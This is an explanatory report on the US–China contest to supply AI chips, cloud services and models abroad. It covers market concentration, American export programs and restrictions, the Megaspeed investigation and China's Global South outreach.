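# The contest to supply the world's AI: exported infrastructure, low-cost models and national dependence

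## The layers of AI and who supplies them

The United States and China are the two largest suppliers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each wants other countries to build on its chips, cloud services and models. Most countries buy them from abroad. Governments treat these purchases as a matter of foreign policy as well as trade, because the supplier's government hopes to gain influence and the buyer's has to consider what happens if the supplier later changes its terms or leaves.

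If a health ministry wants a chatbot to answer questions about clinics and vaccinations in the national language, it has to decide which model will write the answers, whose computers will run the model, and which chips those computers will contain.

The model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets by training the system on very large amounts of text. The ministry mostly needs inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the parameters of their main models private. Customers of these closed models send questions and receive answers through an API, the interface to a model that someone else hosts. Other developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, publish parameters for anyone to download. The ministry could copy one of these open-weight models, train it further on text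 in its own language and run it on any suitable machine, within the terms of the licence. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were available through an API. Open weights with no restriction on use were the next most common form of release.

To run the model, the ministry could build a data centre, rent machines from a cloud company such as Amazon or Alibaba, or pay an inference provider, a firm that runs models (often other companies') and sells access to them. Sellers of access usually charge by the token, a unit of text roughly three-quarters of an English word long. If citizens ask 50,000 questions a day and each exchange runs to 300 words, the ministry will use about 20 million tokens a day, so small differences in the price per token add up.

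Wherever the model runs, most of the computation happens on accelerators, which are chips specialised for the parallel arithmetic of training and inference. Nvidia, an American company, sells the best-known ones, and Huawei of China makes a rival line called Ascend. Suppliers from different countries can be combined in one system. For example, the ministry could run a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia accelerators in an American company's data centre, behind an application that local programmers wrote. Chips, data centres and cloud services, models and applications together make up the AI stack.

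### Who supplies each layer

American companies design most of the world's accelerators. Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI. Google came second by volume, mainly with chips for its own data centres. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of chips by number in 2025, but its chips are weaker. A forecast in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has Huawei producing less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Nvidia's more serious competition may be American. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the Google chips Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

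Designing an accelerator and making one are separate businesses. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all leading accelerators, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. To print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, TSMC and the memory makers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, so Huawei's chips come from a separate manufacturing chain.

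Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which could add a few percentage points. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of all computing power in China, though the range is very wide.

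The cloud companies' market shares matter more to a ministry that rents its machines. Customers worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon took 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a total of 61%. Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, took 4%, about the same share it has held for several years. These figures cover ordinary computing as well as AI, so they are only a rough guide to who could host a large model.

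At the model layer, China matches or leads the United States on some measures and is far behind on others. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable American models released in 2025, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, Akimitsu (2026) counts 79 Chinese and 68 American models in a wider list of 164 frontier models for the same year. Both lists draw on Epoch AI's data but use different inclusion criteria, and neither gives more weight to widely used models.

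Usage figures favour China more strongly. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to many competing models, compared with 33% for American developers. But these figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run downloaded models on their own machines, and Akimitsu warns that they are a snapshot of one platform. Revenue figures also suggest that OpenRouter's shares do not represent the world market. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

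### How concentrated each layer is

Shares like these are hard to compare across layers, because one market may have three suppliers and another twenty. Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for this. It is the sum of the squared market shares of all the suppliers, with each share in per cent. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives shares of 29%, 20% and 13% for Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the third quarter of 2025, so the cloud index works out as:

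> HHI ≈ 29² + 20² + 13²
> = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410

Squaring the shares gives large suppliers most of the weight. A company with 2% of the market adds only 4 points, so leaving out the small providers changes the index little. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is about seven for cloud. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The same three-company sum with the 2026 shares is 1,293, so Google's growth at Amazon's expense has made the cloud market slightly less concentrated.

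Akimitsu calculated or collected index values as of July 2026 for layers from models to minerals. Concentration is lowest at the end of the supply chain nearest the ministry and much higher upstream.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
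| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 (countries) |

Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into a working accelerator. Akimitsu gives no concentration index for accelerators, but cites an analysts' estimate that one firm supplies about 86% of them. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share lower, at 66% of capacity, but even that share would add more than 4,300 points to the index.

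These numbers vary in quality. The lithography score is 10,000 by definition, since there is only one maker. The score for models rests on OpenRouter's traffic on a single day, 20 July 2026, and Akimitsu labels the cloud figure a proxy because it measures revenue rather than installed computing capacity. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is so large that better data would be unlikely to close it.

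The low scores for models and cloud are somewhat misleading about national dependence, because the index measures concentration by firm. A ministry worried about the US government gains little from being able to choose between Amazon and Microsoft. Akimitsu recalculated the model index by the developer's country and got about 2,977 for 2023 and 5,539 for 2026. The later figure rests on only 23 models, but the full-year shares for 2025 still give roughly 4,000. The cloud index changes even more when calculated by country. The American companies to which Haranas assigns 2% or more of the market hold 74% combined, which alone contributes nearly 5,500 (74 squared) to the index. Measured by country, both layers are well over the American threshold.

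A choice of models can also hide a shared supplier. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several models may all depend on the same cloud company or the same maker of accelerators. Some Chinese models, for instance, run on American chips.

The danger from a concentrated layer depends on its share of the final cost. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by about θ%. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so even a steep price rise barely matters to the chip's buyer. But a chip that needs gallium cannot be made without it, so Akimitsu argues that the threat from such inputs is the loss of supply. At the other end of the chain, tokens may be a large part of what the ministry's chatbot costs to run, so either a higher price or a cut-off would hurt the ministry.

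### Dependence and leverage

A high index shows that a buyer has few alternatives, but not how badly the buyer would suffer without its present supplier or whether anyone could profit from threatening to withdraw. Dependence here means a country's exposure to harm if a foreign supplier withdraws or changes its terms, because replacing that supplier would be slow or expensive. Leverage means the concessions that the supplier, or its government, can obtain by threatening to do so. Market share is at best a rough guide to either, because both depend a good deal on switching costs. A supplier with 60% of a market may have little leverage over customers who can switch in an afternoon, while one with 5% may have a lot over the few who cannot.

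The idea that trade produces this kind of power goes back to the economist Albert O. Hirschman, who introduced the sum of squared shares in 1945 and published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* the same year. The book's central idea was what he called the influence effect, which the economist Barry Eichengreen explains as a dominant state's ability to arrange its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself. Suppose a small country does 40% of its trade with a large neighbour, and that trade is only 2% of the neighbour's total. Both lose if the trade stops, but the neighbour can wait much longer, and both know it. Looking back in *Beyond asymmetry* (online 2009), Hirschman wrote that power was based on such asymmetries and the possibility of manipulating them. The ministry's contract with a large cloud company is similarly asymmetric, because it is trivial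 to the company but possibly essential to the ministry.

Hirschman's argument concerns pairs of countries, while *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines networks in which money, goods or information pass through a few heavily connected hubs. A state with authority over a hub can gather information from what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. The paper opens with the American decision of May 2018 to reimpose sanctions on Iran. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States, and they mattered because so much international finance runs through American institutions.

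Farrell and Newman argue that a state that controls a hub also needs legal jurisdiction over the companies that operate it and domestic institutions able to compel them. They test this on two networks. In financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, the United States can collect information and exclude others, provided its allies agree. On the internet it can collect information without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

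The condition about allies matters for AI because companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan dominate the two most concentrated steps of chipmaking in the table, EUV lithography and advanced packaging. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which shows that it has the required institutions for accelerators. A model behind an API also fits the pattern, because every request passes through the host's machines, where a government with the right legal powers could demand to see the request or have it blocked. When the ministry runs a model stored on its own disks, its requests don't pass through a hub, although the accelerators it uses came through one.

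Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye took an earlier, more optimistic view of such networks, holding that they have several possible hubs and that asymmetries tend to shrink as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman dispute this, arguing that large networks tend to produce hubs and that the resulting imbalances last. Each view fits part of the AI stack. Two rival countries already produce models in comparable numbers, while nobody outside the Netherlands makes EUV machines.

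Four views compete in the policy debate. One is that the United States should sell its whole stack abroad, if possible as a full-stack export package of chips, cloud, models, security and applications, before China fills the demand. Another is that it should export less and keep scarce computing power at home or under close control. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, combines parts of both, urging Washington to promote exports of less advanced computing power while keeping the most powerful systems in America and among its closest allies. The third is that Washington's choice between these policies matters little, because cheap Chinese open-weight models will win most countries anyway. The fourth is that buyers should depend on neither power and invest in sovereign AI, meaning infrastructure, models or data under national control. These views rest on different factual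 assumptions. The case for exporting the stack assumes that customers will find it hard to leave once they have bought, which may be true of chips but false of models. The prediction that Chinese models will win assumes that their prices will stay low, which depends partly on whether subsidies pay for them. Advocates of independence have to show that suppliers do cut customers off and that a country of ordinary size can afford an alternative. All four views include claims about what governments and developers will choose, which can be compared with their choices so far.

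## American arguments for exporting the whole stack and for exporting less

American policy on selling AI abroad has changed direction several times since January 2025. That month the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule capping the accelerators that most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, and in July President Trump ordered the government to promote exports of the whole stack. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced the first packages it will promote under his order. The same day it filed a rule that makes advanced chips harder to sell in five countries. Those who want to export more and those who want to export less both want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about whether foreign sales lengthen or shorten that lead.

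### The argument for exporting the stack

The Trump administration announced its policy in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Under the plan, the Commerce and State departments would work with industry to offer allies "secure, full-stack AI export packages", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, on 23 July. The order commits the government to reducing "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", a phrase that Commerce repeated in a Federal Register notice that October. The order also has the broader aim of seeing "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide, CyberScoop reports.

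William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, has since said that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies" (International Trade Administration, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). David Fogel, another Commerce official, called the competition "a race America has to win" (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Outside the government, *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (Fedasiuk, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, calls America the world's supplier of advanced computing power and favours exporting it, "just not to China".

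The reasoning behind these statements has four steps:

1. Countries that buy American systems early adopt American technical standards along with them.
2. Local developers build on those systems, which makes a later change of supplier expensive.
3. The revenue helps American companies pay for the next generation of chips and models.
4. Chinese suppliers who arrive later with a comparable offer find the customers taken.

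Advocates mostly assume that American standards will follow American exports. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that American usage and development standards will spread with the technology and decide "the values and victors of the future". But selling a system abroad doesn't automatically give Washington a say in the rules that govern it. A health ministry can run an American cloud service under its own country's privacy and procurement laws, and many governments already require personal data to stay in the country.

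The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* warns that when a country adopts Chinese platforms, relationships deepen, switching costs rise, and the governance assumptions in the original design outlast the contract. *America's AI Exports Program*, a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains how American suppliers might keep customers in a similar way. According to the report, a cloud customer rents chips, platform services and applications together and pays for them continuously, so a Chinese competitor has to match all of them. A customer who buys only the chips can run Chinese platforms and applications on them. If IFP is right, the case for early sales is much stronger for rented services than for shipped hardware, although the biggest announcements tend to be measured in chips.

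The revenue argument also has some support, but the amount of revenue at stake is uncertain. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) write in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* that too much control would shut American companies out of large markets and probably slow AI development. On Epoch AI's estimates of where computing power has gone since 2022, foreign buyers took about a fifth of what went to countries other than China (18% out of 90%). If prices were similar everywhere, halving those sales would cost chipmakers about a tenth of their revenue outside China, and less if American customers bought the leftover chips. This calculation excludes cloud services that foreigners rent from data centres in America, so it understates what foreign customers pay the industry as a whole.

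China could more plausibly fill the market first among small customers than among large ones. Huawei makes too few chips to equip a Gulf state with hundreds of thousands of accelerators soon. But the ministry's chatbot, at 20 million tokens a day, needs an average of only about 230 tokens a second, which a single modern server can generate when running any of many models. Huawei and Alibaba already market "AI in a box" to such buyers, combining Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and ready-trained models, according to *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), a comment by the Center for a New American Security. The urgency officials describe therefore makes most sense in smaller and poorer markets.

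Egan, also at CNAS, adds that export restrictions can create competitors to American suppliers. China is putting close to $100 billion into chipmaking through a state fund, and even close American allies have called for computing power from non-American suppliers. If Washington rations its chips, more allies may look for alternatives. Egan would still limit the most powerful systems to close allies.

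### How the American AI Exports Program works

Under the order, Commerce had until 21 October 2025 to call for proposals from industry. Instead, it collected 238 public comments that autumn and did not open the call until 1 April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and at times confused.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules for pre-set consortia, which are standing teams of companies that offer a complete stack to foreign markets and don't need to have a buyer yet. One American company, the anchor member, leads the team and submits the proposal. The largest supplier by value at each layer must be a member. Every package has to cover five layers: chips, data centres and cloud as a single layer, data preparation, models,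 security, and applications. The usual division has four layers because it counts chips separately from data centres and cloud but leaves out data preparation and security.

| Layer | Condition on content or ownership |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services | Presumed acceptable if at least 51% of the hardware portion's value is American |
| Data pipelines and labelling | No supplier from, or under the control of, a country of concern |
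| AI models and systems | Owner of the model at least 51% American, with an exception for some open-weight models |
| Security for models and systems | Same as for data |
| Applications | Same as for data |

Companies from a "country of concern", a category in American law that includes China, cannot join a consortium, even as subcontractors or local partners.

The 51% figure for hardware is a presumption rather than a strict minimum. A package that reaches it normally satisfies the domestic-content part of the review, but Commerce may still reject it on other grounds. A package that falls short isn't automatically rejected, although officials may ask for changes. The calculation counts value from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and related services. A strict minimum could have been hard to meet, since Taiwanese and South Korean companies make much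 of a leading accelerator.

The rules for models are tighter. The program excludes all Chinese open-weight models, while an open-weight model from, say, a French developer can qualify if an American company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. Consortia therefore cannot offer the models that developers on OpenRouter use most. A foreign company can also provide the main hardware or the model as a "national champion", but only in exceptional cases and in a package for its own country. That provision may appeal to governments that want local companies to supply part of the stack. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke of a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), and Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* (2026) reported that Commerce was presenting the program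 as a response to demands for sovereignty.

If Commerce approves a package, American diplomats can present it to the health ministry as one of several options. The consortium may get help with introductions, quicker attention to its export-licence applications, and referrals to federal lenders and insurers. Commerce promises none of these outcomes. Each lender applies its own standards, licence officers can still refuse, and the ministry may choose something else.

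Applicants submitted 78 packages by the deadline of 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Fogel said this was three times the department's internal estimate, and officials worried that they had too few staff to carry out the work. Commerce had hoped to decide each complete application within 60 days. It announced the first 33 designated consortia on 16 November, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. By then the scheme had become the American SI Exports Program, because another executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.

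Salesforce, an American business-software company, leads one of the 33. Its package runs AI agents on its own models and those of other companies, hosted on its cloud architecture. Salesforce already supplied governments in more than 30 countries, and Stan names no new buyer. On 30 November, Commerce was due to open a second phase for "on-demand" consortia, which companies form to pursue a single deal. These need to cover only the layers the customer wants.

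Governments have negotiated the largest chip deals directly with each other. In May 2025, before the program existed, the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan. On 23 November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce promised to authorise exports of up to 300,000 chips to Qatar through 2028, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company could receive 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 would go to data centres that American companies run in Qatar. Commerce did not present the deal as part of the exports program.

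### Whether the program changes what gets sold

Some supporters of exporting doubt that the program will add much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to treat it as economic statecraft and warn against using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. IFP estimates that by 2025 American companies already accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States and directly operated over a quarter of those facilities. Commerce says it will approve every eligible proposal it finds to be in the national interest, without ranking them, so a company with an established foreign business can win official backing for what it already sells.

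Public funding is small compared with private investment. IFP puts the combined authorised funding of the two likely federal lenders at about $305 billion over six years, or roughly $51 billion a year. That is less than 8% of the $650 billion the largest American cloud companies expected to invest in AI in 2026, and it also has to cover energy, transport, minerals and everything else the two agencies support.

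Winter-Levy had already helped write IFP's report, which proposes a remedy. It advises the government to concentrate its money on places where American and Chinese companies are still competing for influence, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and to spend less effort on the European Union and the Gulf, where American companies are well established. The report also suggests smaller packages where demand is modest, citing a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. Finally, it recommends that Commerce measure results by how quickly data centres open, how much customers use them and whether they renew their cloud contracts.

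Commerce's rules already included part of this before Winter-Levy and Tawil's article appeared. Under the call for proposals, a package generally has a stronger case if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But the department could still approve packages for any market. The on-demand phase may make the problem worse, because its consortia form around opportunities that companies have already found.

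A better reply is that a modest intervention can decide a close contest. Loan guarantees lower a buyer's borrowing costs, and political-risk insurance can bring in investors who would otherwise stay away. IFP also cites figures from the US Trade and Development Agency, which finances feasibility studies, showing $231 of American exports for every dollar it spent in 2024. But that ratio doesn't measure how many of those exports would have happened without the spending. None of IFP's proposed measures quite does that either. Comparing approved applicants with similar companies that Commerce turned down would come closer.

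### The argument for exporting less

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most comprehensive attempt to limit exports. It required a licence to export advanced accelerators to almost any country and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy them with few limits, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China, remained largely shut out. Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, faced caps on how many they could buy. The rule also controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

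A company from the middle tier could apply for special authorisation to install computing power equal to about 320,000 advanced accelerators in a country by the end of 2027. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that officials set these allowances one generation behind what they thought the most advanced models would need. Middle-tier countries could therefore run AI services on a large scale but would struggle to train a model that rivalled the best American ones.

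Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe the rule as an attempt to combine control over the technology, promotion of American products and negotiating leverage. A government that wanted more chips would have had to offer Washington something in return. Industry and several partner countries protested, and in May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In their Carnegie Endowment article, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy instead proposed repairing it by keeping the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland better, doing more against smuggling, and using chips to strike deals with countries that lean towards neither power.

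Later agreements were much more generous. The Emirati arrangement allows more chips in one year than the rule would have let an authorised company install in a country by the end of 2027. Qatar's total is similar to the old allowance in number of chips but will provide far more computing power, which is what the rule measured. The old allowance equals 320,000 chips of a 2022 model, and an accelerator delivered in 2028 will do far more work than one of those.

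#### Scarce chips

Chip supply can't grow quickly, because it depends on TSMC and a few memory makers. If American developers would buy every chip available, each chip sold abroad is one they can't use to train models, run experiments or serve customers. Egan supports exports and calls computing power the engine of AI progress, but anyone who accepts that premise also has a strong reason to keep as much computing power as possible in the United States.

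How strong depends on what would have happened to the exported chips. Let *d* be the share of them that American customers would otherwise have bought and put to work. For a sale of 100,000 chips:

> chips lost to American users = 100,000 × *d*
> additional chips sold = 100,000 × (1 − *d*)

At *d* = 0.9, exporting takes 90,000 chips from American users and adds only 10,000 to the makers' sales. At *d* = 0.2, it takes 20,000 and adds 80,000. The revenue argument for exporting and the scarcity argument against it therefore can't both be at full strength. When chips are scarce enough for exports to hurt American developers, exports bring in little extra money unless foreign buyers pay more.

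The $650 billion that American cloud companies planned to invest in 2026 suggests that *d* is high. Egan argues that it might be lower because permits and electricity limit how fast Americans can build data centres. An accelerator in Virginia can't train models until it has a power connection. Over several years, foreign orders might also lead TSMC and the memory makers to expand, so that each chip sold abroad would reduce the supply to American users by less than one chip.

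The strength of the scarcity argument also depends on who owns the chips. Two-thirds of the chips in the Qatar deal would go to data centres run by American companies, which might use them for American customers. Only the remaining 100,000 would clearly pass to a foreign owner. The argument is strongest against sales to foreign owners, and weaker against an American company that builds abroad because it can get electricity there sooner.

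#### Security of large clusters

The location of a data centre also affects who controls it in a crisis. Egan worries that undemocratic governments with capital, spare energy and quick permitting could build larger computing clusters than America's if Washington sold them the chips without safeguards. IFP notes that an American operator can check its customers' identities, record how they use the machines and revoke their access, whereas a company that sells hardware abroad can no longer monitor or control it after export. A host government could seize even an American-run data centre, and no sales contract could prevent that.

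The Commerce Department responds by attaching conditions. The Qatar deal sets requirements for physical access, remote access and customer identity, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor compliance. If Qatar breaks the terms, Washington will have a reason to withhold later shipments. The conditions give it less help in recovering chips that have already arrived, so spreading deliveries over several years is itself a useful safeguard.

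### Rented chips, Megaspeed and the remote-access rule

Chinese companies have been able to use American accelerators without importing them, by renting them from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. American rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but did not clearly prohibit such rentals. Lawfare reported in mid-2026 that American chips had helped Chinese developers come within a few months of the leading American models. If some of that computing power came from data centres in friendly countries, more exports to those countries could also have helped America's main competitors. This is a serious problem for the case for exports, because even an honest buyer with secure premises may rent to Chinese customers.

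The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that its chip deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion. The US government began looking into the company in 2024 over suspicions that chips had gone to restricted destinations. According to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026), investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. After an inspection in Singapore, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

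Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, and Nvidia has said it investigated and debunked the claims, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Public attention grew in the autumn of 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after reports of a relationship with Megaspeed's former head. On 12 November Megaspeed said it was examining its own export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Singapore's police had found no offence, though investigations continued, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

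The case doesn't yet establish that Megaspeed diverted any chips, but it shows that American officials could investigate a very large customer for two years, with help from the manufacturer and a friendly government, without publicly settling where all the chips went. If smugglers did ship them to China, they broke existing rules. That would be an argument for better enforcement and closer checks on buyers, but it would be little evidence about the effects of lawful renting.

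Commerce dealt with both problems through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The requirement also covers a data centre that takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Commerce exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

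Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023, scores about 15,800:

> 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The number is smaller with newer chips. A cluster of that size would be tiny for training a leading model, so the threshold also covers projects much smaller than the largest. It applies to the combined total at one data centre, or across several that are linked and operate as one. Companies could still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres, although splitting the work this way makes training harder. Data centres already over the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence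 to continue.

The rule's second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees an above-normal risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A local company that wants its own accelerators will face more delay than Amazon or Microsoft would in the same city. The rule pushes these countries towards American-run cloud services, which IFP recommends for both commercial and security reasons. It also leaves customers with a supplier that can revoke access, as happened to Anthropic's customers when Washington briefly shut off the company's newest models in June 2026.

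The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents promoting exports and restricting them as compatible policies. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the United States remains committed to promoting American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial purposes. The new rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, but adds a licence requirement for the five countries that Commerce regards as risky.

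### What would change the minds of each side

Much of this dispute depends on things that could be measured. The case for exporting the whole stack would be weaker if customers let their American cloud contracts lapse and moved to Chinese services within a few years, because early sales would then have won little of lasting value. There would also be less reason to hurry if Chinese companies proved unable to supply the markets that Americans leave alone, since waiting would do less harm than officials claim. And if audits found Chinese developers training their best models on exported chips, the sales would be helping the competitor that the policy aims to hold off.

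The state of the American chip market is the most important evidence for people who want to export less. The scarcity argument would be weaker if accelerators sat unused for lack of electricity, or if foreign orders paid for a rapid increase in production. Several years of inspections that accounted for nearly all exported chips would weaken the security argument. A surge in Huawei's foreign sales after new American restrictions would also count against exporting less, since it would suggest that the controls were pushing foreign buyers toward Chinese suppliers.

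Brazil and Indonesia may provide some of this evidence soon. IFP lists both as places where American export support could matter most, and both now face the new licence requirement. If their data-centre companies turn to Huawei when licences are slow, Egan's warning about driving buyers to other suppliers will look well founded. If they wait, or rent from American companies, the restrictions will have cost American exporters little.

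## The argument that cheap Chinese models will win most countries

Buyers in Brazil and Indonesia now need licences for chips, but developers there can download a Chinese open-weight model without Washington's permission and run it on machines they already own or rent. Many people in Beijing and Washington expect this to matter more than any export program. They think cheap, downloadable Chinese models will become the usual choice in most countries, even if American models stay somewhat better. Chinese officials and developers call that shared development, while American analysts and companies call it a threat.

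### What China offers other countries

China's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is mostly about the Chinese economy. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) sets targets such as raising the penetration of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027. In one short section on other countries, the State Council describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and promises to push for open-source technology, cooperate on computing power, data and talent, and help the Global South (developing countries, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America) build its own capabilities. The section on open source shows that China hopes to gain "internationally influential open-source projects and development tools". To that end, the State Council encourages universities to count open-source work towards course credits.

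The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published a month earlier by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is more detailed. It proposes cross-border open-source communities and shared technical documentation. Its infrastructure proposals cover clean power, networks, data centres and common standards for computing power, with particular support for the Global South. Training would come through courses and joint laboratories. Nearly all of these proposals are phrased as "we need to" and have no budgets or deadlines. The plan also limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, so Beijing could withhold its best models without contradicting the plan.

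President Xi Jinping gave details of the offer when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. China will provide 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years (Xi, 2026). Shared among 100 developing countries, that comes to ten places a year each. China will also set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and let 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system. Xi promised no chips, whereas Washington's deal with Qatar alone covers up to 300,000. On the same day, the Chinese government (2026) released an action plan for AI cooperation that calls for wider access to data, computing services and open-source models.

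Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) describes that plan as a to-do list for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, of which 16 are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which are all subject to the new American licence requirement. India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list.

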